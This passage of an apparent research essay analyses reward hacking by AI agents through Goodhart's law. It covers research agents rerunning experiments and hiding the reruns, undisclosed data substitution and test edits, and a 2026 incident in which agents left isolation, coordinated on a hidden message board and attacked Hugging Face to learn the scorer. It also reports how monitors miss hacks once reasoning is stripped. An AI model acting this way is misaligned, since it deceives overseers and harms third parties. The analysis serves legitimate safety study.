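A direct test of the pressure hypothesis would make the agent try harder while keeping the task, the shortcut and the instructions the same. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues came close by changing how much their models reasoned. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models, they raised the reasoning budget from 2,480 to 16,000 tokens. All six models they compared exploited their tasks more at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also had at least one setting in which it cheated less when it reasoned more. The Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning.

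Extra attempts also have a small effect. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on contradictory software tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Part of that increase may come from what agents learn about the tests from the feedback, rather than from the extra attempts themselves.

In the games, threatening models with punishment or replacement hardly changed the overall cheating rate, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less when threatened. Ozer and Nti found that, among the three models that cheated in their main experiment, the rate was 67% with a shutdown threat and 68% without one. Telling the same agents that they had failed repeatedly raised it to 86%. That comparison was exploratory, however, and the planned test, which pooled both kinds of pressure, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple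 testing. Agents may also treat a history of failure as evidence that they can't succeed honestly.

Within a single run, changes in permission and visibility have moved cheating rates by tens of percentage points, while changes in effort have mostly moved them by a few. This favours opportunity, but there is no common scale for comparing a sentence of instruction with 13,500 extra tokens of reasoning. A much larger reasoning budget might change cheating rates more.

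The comparison also leaves out pressure during training, which may have created habits that appear when a model has the opportunity to cheat. To test this, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, only one with leaked answers, and then run both in a sealed environment like Gui's with small and large token budgets. If only the copy trained with leaks searched for answers, even on a small budget, that would support Gui's explanation. If both copies searched more as their budgets grew, that would suggest a larger role for pressure during the run.

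## Research agents that inflate their results

A coding agent usually has to satisfy one measure, a set of tests that somebody else wrote. A research agent has to produce a finding that is true and useful, and because nobody can write a test for that in advance, researchers rely on several proxies. A benchmark score measures how well a method does on a standard set of problems, and a significance test estimates how easily chance could have produced the result. A reviewer's rating stands in for the judgement of the field. The person who set the task often reads only the agent's own write-up. Akhbari calls the difference between a computable score and the research's true quality the "proxy-quality gap", and notes that in practice nobody can compute the true quality.

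These proxies build on one another, since the reviewer rates a write-up that reports significance tests on benchmark scores. An agent that chooses the benchmark, runs the experiments and writes the paper can inflate the result at any stage. It can report only the best of many runs, choose a favourable metric or a weak baseline, let test data into training, or claim more than the experiment showed.

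### Reporting the best of many runs

Suppose an agent tests 20 ideas, none of which works. It calls a result significant if chance alone would produce one that strong at most 5% of the time. Each experiment then has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the experiments are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Searching through experiments or analyses for a significant result is called p-hacking. It takes little optimization, since choosing the best of 20 experiments applies only about 4.3 bits. At a 5% significance threshold, 14 experiments are enough for a better-than-even chance of a false success. If the agent reports all 20 experiments, a reader can correct for the search by lowering the threshold for each result to 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false success back to about 5%. A reader who sees only the successful experiment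 doesn't know that a correction is necessary.

If an agent repeats experiments and reports only the successes, most of the results it reports can be false. Suppose that one idea in five works, and that a single experiment gives a significant result for 80% of working ideas and 5% of useless ones. If the agent tests each idea once, 80% of its significant results are real. If it repeats each experiment up to 20 times and reports any success, nearly every working idea passes, but so do 64% of the useless ones. Only 28% of the reported successes are then real.

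This is a pure case of regressional Goodhart. When an agent reruns the same method, every run has the same true quality, so a in the factor a/(a + b) is zero and the best run beats the average only by luck.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) summarizes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents inflated their results. Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for post-training, the stage that refines a language model after its initial training on text. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model uses its earlier mistakes to train itself. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

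Neither agent came close to SDPO's gains. As they struggled, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both agents recognized the reruns would falsely inflate their scores.

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did something similar. These are teams of Claude agents that work on making AI systems behave as intended. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine of these agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven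 days by tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues report that the agents' reward hacks included repeatedly cherry-picking random seeds. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, so trying many seeds means rerunning the same method. The agents could submit results for scoring as often as they liked. Capping submissions suppressed the hacks only when the cap was very strict, such as about ten across hundreds of hours of work, because under looser caps the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully.

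Mild limits on the number of submissions also do little to reduce the inflation caused by luck. If all submissions are equally good and the noise is normally distributed, cutting their number from 1,000 to 100 removes less than a quarter of that inflation.

Luck can't explain most of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97, since the best method also worked on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not used to develop it. But when Wen and colleagues tried another high-scoring method with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, it gained only half a point, within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw a strong enough signal from the model, and they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents worked with.

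In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a later team of these agents worked under closer monitoring, training small open models to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). The researchers detected cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), which they excluded. One of the three main types of cheating was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

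Selecting the highest score inflates results even when it is done honestly. Chen and colleagues point out that each winning score is the highest of roughly 150, which biases it upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good, the winner would look about 2.6 standard errors better than it was. The methods did differ in quality, so the real bias is probably smaller.

Sometimes the designers of a research system build the selection into it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan experiments, run them and write papers. Both ran on models that are now old. The researchers took sets of five completed experiments that ranked the same on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores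 had the worst test score, and asked each system's internal scorer to choose again.

Before the reversal, the AI Scientist v2 chose the top experiment 82% of the time. Afterward it chose that experiment 31.5% of the time, and it chose the one with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time, up from zero. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction but less strongly. Test scores, unlike validation scores, are not supposed to affect the selection.

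This inflates results only slightly when the test set has 10,000 examples, as it did here. If five models were each right 80% of the time, the best score among them would overstate that model's accuracy by about half a percentage point, compared with nearly 5 points on a test set of 100.

### Favourable metrics and weak baselines

An agent can also choose how to measure its result after seeing the data. Suppose two metrics are equally valid and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. Reporting whichever looks better raises the reported result by 1.7 points on average. Like choosing among runs, this is a form of selection, and its effect is regressional.

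An agent can also inflate its results by using a weak baseline. Researchers usually report an improvement, which is the new method's score minus the old method's. If the new method scores 72% and a carefully tuned version of the old one scores 71%, the improvement is 1 point. An agent that runs the old method with poor settings and gets 66% can report an improvement of 6 points. This is causal Goodhart, specifically metric manipulation, because the agent has raised the proxy (the reported improvement) without improving the new method. More data would make the 6-point figure more precise, but it would still overstate the improvement.

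In Epoch AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times, the part of the method within the task's scope achieved 15%.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the two systems would deliberately misuse metrics by letting them choose between two equally justified measures of accuracy. The data were sequences of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined which sequences to accept. One measure gave more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. The researchers corrupted some test labels so that the first measure came out lower in some runs and the second came out lower in others.

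Neither system consistently picked the favourable measure. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-weighted measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, even when it was the less favourable one. When the colour-weighted measure came first, Agent Laboratory usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 mostly reported both but sometimes substituted measures of its own. An agent that chooses a measure by its place in a list may still mislead readers, but it isn't optimizing its apparent success.

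It is less clear whether agents choose benchmarks that inflate their results. Luo and colleagues asked agents to choose four of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. When The AI Scientist v2 saw the best known score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest fifth, compared with 18% when it saw no scores. Choosing easier datasets would inflate its raw scores, but not necessarily its improvement over the best known scores, since high existing scores leave less room to improve. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list 82% of the time.

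A scoring rule can make selective reporting less rewarding. Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement each method achieved on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean of those shares. Because the geometric mean multiplies the shares, a method with shares of 90%, 90% and zero scores zero, although its ordinary average is 60%. The agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimize only one benchmark, the results did not generalize.

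The baselines people choose can also affect how well agents appear to do. Chen and colleagues compared their agents' best methods with ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the agents' methods did better on all seven failures that had human ideas to compare against. But each person submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it, while the agents kept the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

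### Test data in training

If test examples enter a model's training data, the model can memorize their answers. This is an intermediary intervention, like the table of stored outputs in the C compiler.

To detect inflated scores, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems. With 30% reversed, a model that has perfectly learned the rule agrees with only about 70% of the labels. A score well above that suggests that the model has seen the corrupted labels.

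In 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported test accuracies of 100% three times and 97.5% once, although the limit on accuracy was 70% or 80%. This happened because the system had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, not because labels had leaked. It sometimes left the replacement out of the paper. Agent Laboratory also switched to a subset of the data in one run and to synthetic data in another, and disclosed neither. According to its logs, it used synthetic data to speed up training or prototyping.

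Luo and colleagues think that the systems' internal feedback favours quick solutions with high scores. Saving time would be enough to explain some of the substitutions, since Agent Laboratory's synthetic data led to a test accuracy of 66%, below the limit. Whatever the reason for replacing the test data, the reported score no longer measures performance on the original task, yet a reader would take 100% as a result on the original benchmark.

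Information about the answers can also leak through patterns in the data. On the mathematics problems, the agents studied by Wen and colleagues found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. On the coding problems, they grouped solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. The agents could then predict the labels without using the weak teacher, so a high score was no longer evidence that they had found a way to train a strong model from weak supervision. Wen and colleagues stopped using those two datasets to guide the search and used them only to check whether methods generalized.

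The agents in Chen and colleagues' study never saw the benchmark questions, but they knew the benchmarks' names. Some built training data to imitate a benchmark, another of the main types of cheating. To detect overfitting to the benchmarks, the researchers kept an extra benchmark that the agents never saw. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this extra benchmark for all ten failures.

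GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score on Epoch AI's own test by partly reimplementing SDPO, a method whose paper was probably in its training data. It also searched the starting code for that name. The method worked, so the score was a fair measure of performance, but it was no longer evidence that the agent could invent such a method. This leak didn't require cheating, because the training data of newer models was recent enough that it could include the paper.

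### Claims that go beyond the experiment

An overstated write-up raises a reader's confidence without changing the experiment. If an agent overstates its results to raise that confidence, this is metric manipulation, with the reader's confidence as the proxy. If the agent misjudges its evidence, the write-up is still wrong, but Goodhart's law doesn't explain the error.

In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Both described their new mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that their own reasoning showed they had relied on. GPT-6 Astra did not mention SDPO. Owen and Bye say the write-ups by Fable 5 and Sol were not directly untrue, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. The researchers had to check every result.

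Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with $3,000 for model use and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers, which received a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

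Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Before the experiment, 7 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would p-hack or cherry-pick results. The agents began with ambitious claims and dropped them when the results were negative. When a repeat of one experiment seemed to overturn a negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

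The papers still claimed too much. One agent had to detect when a tabular model's input data differ from its training data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, thought its results came from choices the agent had made after seeing the data.

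Readers who have only the paper will often miss such problems. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect four kinds of flaw in balanced sets of research projects. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% when also given the logs and code. The researchers had inserted some of the flaws, so these figures may not apply to flaws that arise naturally.

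Chen and colleagues tried to make the written record more reliable by requiring the agent to write a short paper before each experiment. The agent had to describe its method, data and training settings, and could not change the text after seeing the result. A monitoring model compared the description with the code. These rules make it harder to invent a justification afterwards, but they don't stop an agent from submitting the same method twice. Some agents also concealed a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, to pass the review.

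### Chasing a score or misjudging the evidence?

An agent can overstate its results without optimizing a score. It may not understand how little a small experiment proves. It may also have learned scientific writing from published papers, which tend to emphasize novelty and present successful results, and so oversell its work even if nobody ever rewarded it for doing so.

The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues fit the poor-judgement explanation fairly well. They knew that reviewers would grade their papers, yet both left more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. An agent determined to raise its rating would have kept working. Both agents also overstated negative findings, which are a poor way to impress a conference. However, both gave too much weight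 to the most lenient of their AI reviewers and cited its favourable verdict in their final reports. Some of the collaborators also thought that settling early on a negative result resembled reward hacking, since the agents had to produce a paper and could not give up.

Ignorance is a less likely explanation for the behaviour in Epoch AI's transcripts. An agent that describes its reruns as fishing understands that the gain is noise, and copying the style of published papers wouldn't cause it to run the extra experiments. Owen and Bye still leave open how much of the behaviour was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherence.

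Both studies used GPT-5.6 Sol. Kirgis and colleagues used it to repeat one of their experiments, and it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. In Epoch AI's test, it reran training to get a better number and didn't disclose the reruns. One difference is that Epoch AI set a numerical target, which luck can help an agent reach, while a lucky run does less to satisfy a reviewer who objects to the whole design. But the studies also differed in their tasks, instructions and software, and one run of each is too little to establish why the model behaved differently. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found a large gap between models in how carefully they ran experiments and how they interpreted noisy results.

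Researchers could separate the explanations directly by repeating Epoch AI's task with two groups of agents that are rewarded differently. They would tell one group that its best single run counts, and the other that a separate program will rerun the final method with five new seeds and use the average. Searching for a lucky run would not help the second group, so agents in that group that optimize the score should mostly stop doing it, while those that misunderstand noise should continue.

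The researchers could also ask each agent, outside the write-up, what score it expects from a fresh run. An agent that reports an inflated score of 75% but expects 70% knows the reported figure is too high, while one that expects 75% has misjudged its method. This test depends on the agent answering honestly, so the agent should not be rewarded for a high estimate.

Researchers could also count how many errors favour the agent. Poor judgement alone should produce mistakes that hurt the agent's case about as often as mistakes that help it. If 16 of 20 independent errors favoured the agent's method, chance alone would produce 16 or more favourable errors only 0.6% of the time. However, imitation could produce the same imbalance, because published papers also tend to report successes. To separate imitation from optimization, researchers could compare a model before and after reinforcement learning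 on research tasks. If it oversold its results just as much before that training, the habit probably came from the text it had learned from. If overselling appeared only afterwards, and only when the training had rewarded persuasive write-ups, the reward would be the likelier cause.

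## When the agent works against the measure

Claude Fable 5 described its repeated training runs as fishing for a better score, then barely mentioned them in its write-up. An agent that knows its score is too high and lets readers trust the score seems to be working against them. This could be called adversarial, but researchers define adversarial Goodhart in at least two ways. One definition depends on whose goal the agent pursues, and the other on what the agent does to the proxy. Editing a test file can therefore count as causal Goodhart in one paper and adversarial Goodhart in another.

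### Two definitions

Manheim and Garrabrant call a case adversarial when an agent with a different goal, rather than the person who relies on the measure, breaks it. They divide these cases by where the agent's goal came from.

In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has a goal of its own. It applies selection pressure knowing that the person who relies on the measure will later use it to apply a different pressure. The paper's two equations, one for the developer and one for the agent, describe a case of this kind called Campbell's law. It is named after Donald Campbell, who observed that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

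An agent that selects among candidate databases before the developer does could put a back door into the developer's database. Suppose the agent has 1,000 candidates. Half have a back door and, independently of that, half fit the visible tests closely. If the developer keeps the close-fitting half because it scores higher, half of the databases kept have a back door. Now suppose the agent first discards the close-fitting databases without a back door and the poorly fitting ones with one. Half of the remaining 500 still have a back door, but so do all of the high scorers, which the developer keeps. If the agent had discarded only half of the databases in each of those two groups, two thirds of the high scorers would have a back door.

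In a cobra effect, the agent gets its different goal from the person who relies on the measure. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant write the incentive as an addition to what the agent already wanted:

G(agent, after) = G(agent, before) + M(developer)

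Manheim and Garrabrant describe the normal cobra effect as a form of causal Goodhart. An agent that values the metric changes a cause of it that the developer hadn't observed or that had always been constant, instead of pursuing the goal as the developer hoped. With the reward for cobras, this cause was the number of snakes people bred. With a test suite, it could be the contents of the test file, which stayed constant as long as programmers only worked on the database. In their non-causal cobra effect, the agent responds to the incentive by selecting, which worsens regressional effects or produces extremal ones. For example, a research agent might rerun the same training and report the best run because it has a numerical target.

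Gao and colleagues say that adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy (the model being optimized) "actively manipulates the proxy". Their definition doesn't mention a second goal. They warned that their scaling laws might break down once models became capable of such manipulation. Their causal form, which they illustrate with answer length, doesn't require anyone to intervene, so editing a test doesn't fit it. Under their definitions, an agent that rewrites its tests therefore shows adversarial Goodhart, and so did o3 in 2025 when it replaced the function that graded its work.

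### Whose measure is it?

Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, the same test edit, with the same damage to the score, can be causal Goodhart or a cobra effect, depending on whether the agent's action counts as the developer's own. If the agent is the developer's tool, the edit is causal Goodhart, because the developer has in effect raised the pass rate without improving the database, like the teacher who changes grades. If the agent is a separate party, and a reward for passing tests has given it an incentive to make them pass, the edit is a cobra effect.

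The answer can also depend on whose perspective we take, because the developer who uses a coding agent usually didn't train it. Suppose an AI company rewarded the agent during training whenever tests passed, and the agent now edits a developer's tests. For the company, this is a cobra effect, because its own incentive produced the behaviour. The developer asked only for a working database, so from their perspective the agent already had a goal of its own, which is closer to adversarial misalignment. The distinction is less clear if the developer's prompt tells the agent to get every test passing.

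An agent that wants only a high score arguably has a different goal from the people who set the measure, though one could object that it just takes the goal it received too literally. The objection has some merit. Basketball players who lie about their height use the proxy to get a place on the team, whereas an agent that edits tests in order to pass them wants only the proxy. But the cobra breeders also wanted only the reward, and Manheim and Garrabrant still count them as a second party because their goal differed from that of the authorities.

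The remedy depends on where the agent's goal came from. A cobra effect should weaken when the company stops rewarding the metric, since the agent has no other reason to raise it. An agent that already had its own goal would keep pursuing it and adapt to the next metric. An experiment to test this in trained models would have to begin in training, because a habit rewarded there may persist in later runs without rewards.

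*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and tentatively suggests subdividing it by how the person in charge got the incentive wrong. The highest reward may go to the wrong outcome. Or it may go to the right one, while smaller rewards and penalties lead the agent astray. One agent that was supposed to navigate a room learned to leave immediately because it was penalized for staying but not for leaving. Or the agent may have so much influence over the reports that deceiving the person it works for is easier than achieving the goal. Editing tests and writing false summaries would belong in this last group.

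Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents is a single-agent failure mode, brought about by misaligned goals or failed coordination. If he is right, the same failure can be both "causal" and "adversarial", because "causal" describes how the score went wrong and "adversarial" describes why somebody made it go wrong. A researcher can record both, for instance as metric manipulation by an agent that was pursuing its score. The researcher can often find the manipulation in the files, but needs further evidence to establish the agent's goal.

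### Signs of a different goal

An agent's reasoning about its grader is the weakest sign that it is working against the measure, since any careful programmer thinks about how others will check the work. The evidence is stronger if the agent considers what the grader would miss, or recognizes that the user wouldn't want the result. o3 showed this recognition when METR asked whether its plan followed the user's intention. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of adversarial misalignment similarly requires the agent to act with knowledge of how the other party will choose.

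Concealment is stronger evidence of bad faith, because hiding an edit doesn't make any test pass, and an agent that wrongly believes it may edit the tests has no reason to hide it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all test edits come from agents that misunderstood the task and half from agents that put their score first. The first group leaves the edit out of its summary 5% of the time, through carelessness, and the second group does so 50% of the time. An edit missing from the summary has a 91% chance of coming from an agent that put its score first. For an edit that the agent reports, the chance is still 34%, so reporting an edit is weaker evidence of good faith than concealing it is of bad faith.

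If an agent keeps taking a shortcut after being told not to, it can't simply have assumed that the shortcut was allowed. In Roth and colleagues' experiment with a folder of answers, opening the folder revealed little about an agent's goal until the researchers banned it. The agents that edited tests in *ImpossibleBench* broke an explicit rule. Even breaking a rule can have an innocent explanation if the instructions conflict. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, adding two clarifying sentences ended the cheating. Confusion is a much less likely explanation when an agent finds a new method each time the developer blocks the last one.

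In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) rates incidents on two scales. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness is what it did to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Either can occur without the other. For example, an agent that deletes a protected test and tells the user has overreached but hasn't deceived anyone. If an agent skips a tedious check and claims to have run it, it has deceived the user without crossing any boundary.

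Much of this evidence comes from the agent's written reasoning, which training can change. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model came to mention hacking much less, but its solutions showed more signs of hacking, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them roughly tripled. After such training, a model's failure to mention the grader is weak evidence about its goal.

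### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents looking for another way to pass discovered how to communicate, and about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board. Cheating methods spread there, as they did between teammates in Vaid's experiments. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

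The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had a general way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check the record of each run and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. They therefore spent days on ways to make cheating look legitimate. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents' first method would apparently have worked. The Redwood researcher's own summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), gives some less common reasons for joining, such as finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared infrastructure.

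The agents showed all three signs of a different goal. They reasoned at length about the scorer, looked for ways to alter the records of their own work, and joined the attack although they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. This is adversarial Goodhart, or at least a sustained attempt at it, under the definition that Gao and colleagues use.

Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, the finding on motive fits a cobra effect better than adversarial misalignment. Most of these agents were trying to get a passing score, which is what the test rewarded. Greenblatt adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though they tried to deceive the scorer. A hidden aim would have given them more reason to mislead people.

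Some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others, which fits this account less well because an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that. Some of them believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. That explains why they were willing to take the risk, but not why they wanted to help the others.

These conclusions apply mainly to one unusual model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The investigators had about 1,300 long transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises, so they had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and METR describes those agents as often unreliable. The incident also harmed Hugging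 Face, which was not part of the test. None of the four forms describes that harm, because Goodhart's law is about damage to a measure.

### Terminal Wrench and its eleven categories

The hacks collected in *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) can be used to test how well the labels work. The researchers started with 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks and ran more than 40,000 trials to find tasks that an agent could pass without solving them as intended. They confirmed 331 such tasks. Their dataset contains 3,632 step-by-step records of successful hacks by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

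The hacks fall into 11 overlapping categories, with nearly 1.8 labels per trajectory on average. The most common category, hollow implementation, covers 2,243 trajectories in which the solution passed every test but contained no real logic. In 1,071 trajectories, the agent fabricated the expected output. In 849, it satisfied the letter of the specification but not its intent, and in 529, it read the answer key or the source code of the verifier, the program that checks the solution.

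*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) classifies hollow implementations and fabricated outputs as extremal Goodhart, loopholes as causal, and reading the verifier as adversarial. By this mapping, 71% of the labels in the four categories are extremal, 18% causal and 11% adversarial. The original definitions of these forms give a very different breakdown, so the 71% doesn't show that extremal Goodhart is the most common failure of coding agents.

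Belenky and colleagues define the extremal form as further optimization past some threshold making the true objective worse. They consider hollow implementations extremal because the solution satisfies the verifier "to the point of pathology". That phrase describes how bad the result is, whereas the original extremal form depends on how the result came about, through selection into unfamiliar states. An agent that works out what the tests check and writes only that, or one that fabricates the output, is making an intermediary intervention, which is causal. Some hollow implementations might still pass a proper test for extremal effects, but labeling them extremal doesn't show that they would.

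Reading the verifier changes neither the score nor the software, so no form of Goodhart's law applies until the agent uses what it has read. Using it to produce the expected answers is again an intermediary intervention. Belenky and colleagues call this adversarial because they define the adversarial form as an optimizer exploiting the gap between the proxy and the true objective. But an agent that deliberately writes a hollow implementation exploits the same gap, so under their definition nearly every deliberate hack would be adversarial, including the ones they call extremal. A trajectory in which an agent reads the answer key and then fabricates the output would get both labels.

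The mapping may be the wrong way round for loopholes. Suppose a specification omits a condition that ordinary programmers always meet, such as not deleting the user's data to save space. If selection on the specification leads to programs that violate the condition, this resembles model insufficiency, a subtype of the extremal form. If an agent notices the omission and immediately uses it, the case is closer to causal Goodhart. The loophole category does not distinguish between these two cases.

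The other definitions also differ from the originals. Belenky and colleagues describe the regressional form as a correlation that degrades under optimization, whereas in the original model the correlation stays the same and the shortfall comes from selecting for noise. They also label two similar acts differently. In their examples, writing trivial tests to maximize coverage is extremal, while adding unit tests that pass without the usual development effort behind them is causal.

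### Hacks that the prompt requested

The trajectories in *Terminal Wrench* provide even less evidence about the agents' goals, because Bercovich and colleagues added a passage to each prompt telling the agent to get past the verifier by some means other than the intended solution. An agent that did so was following instructions. Any goal at odds with that of the benchmark's makers belonged to the researchers, who wanted to find flaws so that people could fix them. The runs are good evidence that the verifiers have weaknesses the agents can exploit, but they don't show how often agents would do this unprompted or whether an agent would act against its user.

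Some agents didn't follow the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42% of its runs with the added passage, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude may have tended to avoid cheating, or it may have been better than the other models at finding legitimate solutions.

The added passage also makes it harder to infer an agent's goal from its reasoning. Belenky and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each transcript was, from 0 to 1. The median was 0.05 for ordinary successful runs, but 0.94 for runs in which the agent was told to hack and no hack earned a reward. Some of those may have been failed hacks, but about half were legitimate solutions. Their high scores apparently resulted from talk about hacking, which came from the prompt.

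Hacks are harder to detect from an agent's actions alone. With the full transcripts, the monitor used by Bercovich and colleagues caught 82% of hacks and wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 62% of hacks after they rewrote the agents' reasoning to remove explicit mentions of hacking, and 44% after they removed all of the agents' commentary. A monitor that often can't tell from the commands whether a hack took place will have even more trouble telling what the agent wanted.

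### An earlier mapping

Krakovna and Kumar had made a more careful attempt earlier, in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's law* (2019). They compared four levels: what the designer wants, the objective the designer states, the code that implements it and the agent's eventual behaviour. Each form of Goodhart's law corresponds to a gap between two of these levels.

Krakovna and Kumar place specification gaming in the gap between the best available proxy and the objective that the designer states, and they classify it as extremal. In a boat-racing game, for instance, an agent scored highest by going in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of following the course. The designers had expected the score to track progress around the course, but at the highest scores it didn't, which Krakovna and Kumar count as a change of regime. They also classify harmful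 side effects as extremal, but attribute them to model insufficiency. If the stated objective gives no weight to a vase, an agent can maximize that objective whether or not the vase breaks.

Tampering falls in the gap between the stated objective and its implementation, and they call it causal. They draw it as

U* → U ← W

where U* is the goal, U is the proxy and W is something else that affects the proxy. The agent changes W. In a game where an agent should collect diamonds, for example, it could alter the reward function so that rocks count as well.

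This mapping offers a simple rule for coding agents. Tampering with the grader is causal, and gaming the specification while leaving the grader intact is extremal. Editing a test is tampering, so the rule makes it causal, as do Manheim and Garrabrant. The two schemes disagree about Codex's "compiler", the 2,900-line table of stored outputs. Codex didn't touch the grader, so the rule would make the table extremal, while Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions make it an intermediary intervention. The mapping therefore gives Belenky and colleagues some precedent for calling hollow implementations extremal.

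The causal label still seems better for the table, because Garrabrant's sampling test gives the same result for the table as for special-casing. Krakovna and Kumar also write that the extremal form is more relevant to selection and the causal form to control, meaning direct action on the world. An agent that sees the tests and writes the matching outputs is acting directly. The label would be less clear if the table had emerged gradually from thousands of variations that nobody designed.

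Krakovna and Kumar were unsure where the adversarial form belongs, because an adversary can exploit any of the gaps. They assign only one case to it, deceptive alignment, in which a model that has acquired its own goal during training behaves well to keep that goal. They use "adversarial" much more narrowly than Belenky and colleagues do in their mapping, and none of the test edits or hollow implementations described so far is evidence of deceptive alignment.

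### Labels for common behaviours

The table gives a defensible mechanism for each behaviour under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions. The last column lists evidence that would support adding the adversarial label, regardless of whether the agent's different goal came from an incentive.

| Behaviour | Mechanism | Evidence for "adversarial as well" |
|---|---|---|
| A search loop keeps the best of many honest attempts | Regressional, and possibly extremal under strong selection | None from the selection itself |
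| A research agent reruns an experiment and reports the best run | Regressional | The agent knows the gain is luck and leaves out the reruns |
| A very simple method happens to pass | Weak proxy, or regressional if someone selected it for its score | The agent knows the method fails elsewhere and claims otherwise |
| A program returns stored answers | Causal (intermediary) | The agent disguises the stored answers or ignores a ban |
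| A hollow implementation fits known checks | Causal (intermediary) | The agent describes it as complete |
| The agent adds unused code to satisfy an automatic check | Causal (intermediary) | The agent invents a purpose for the code |
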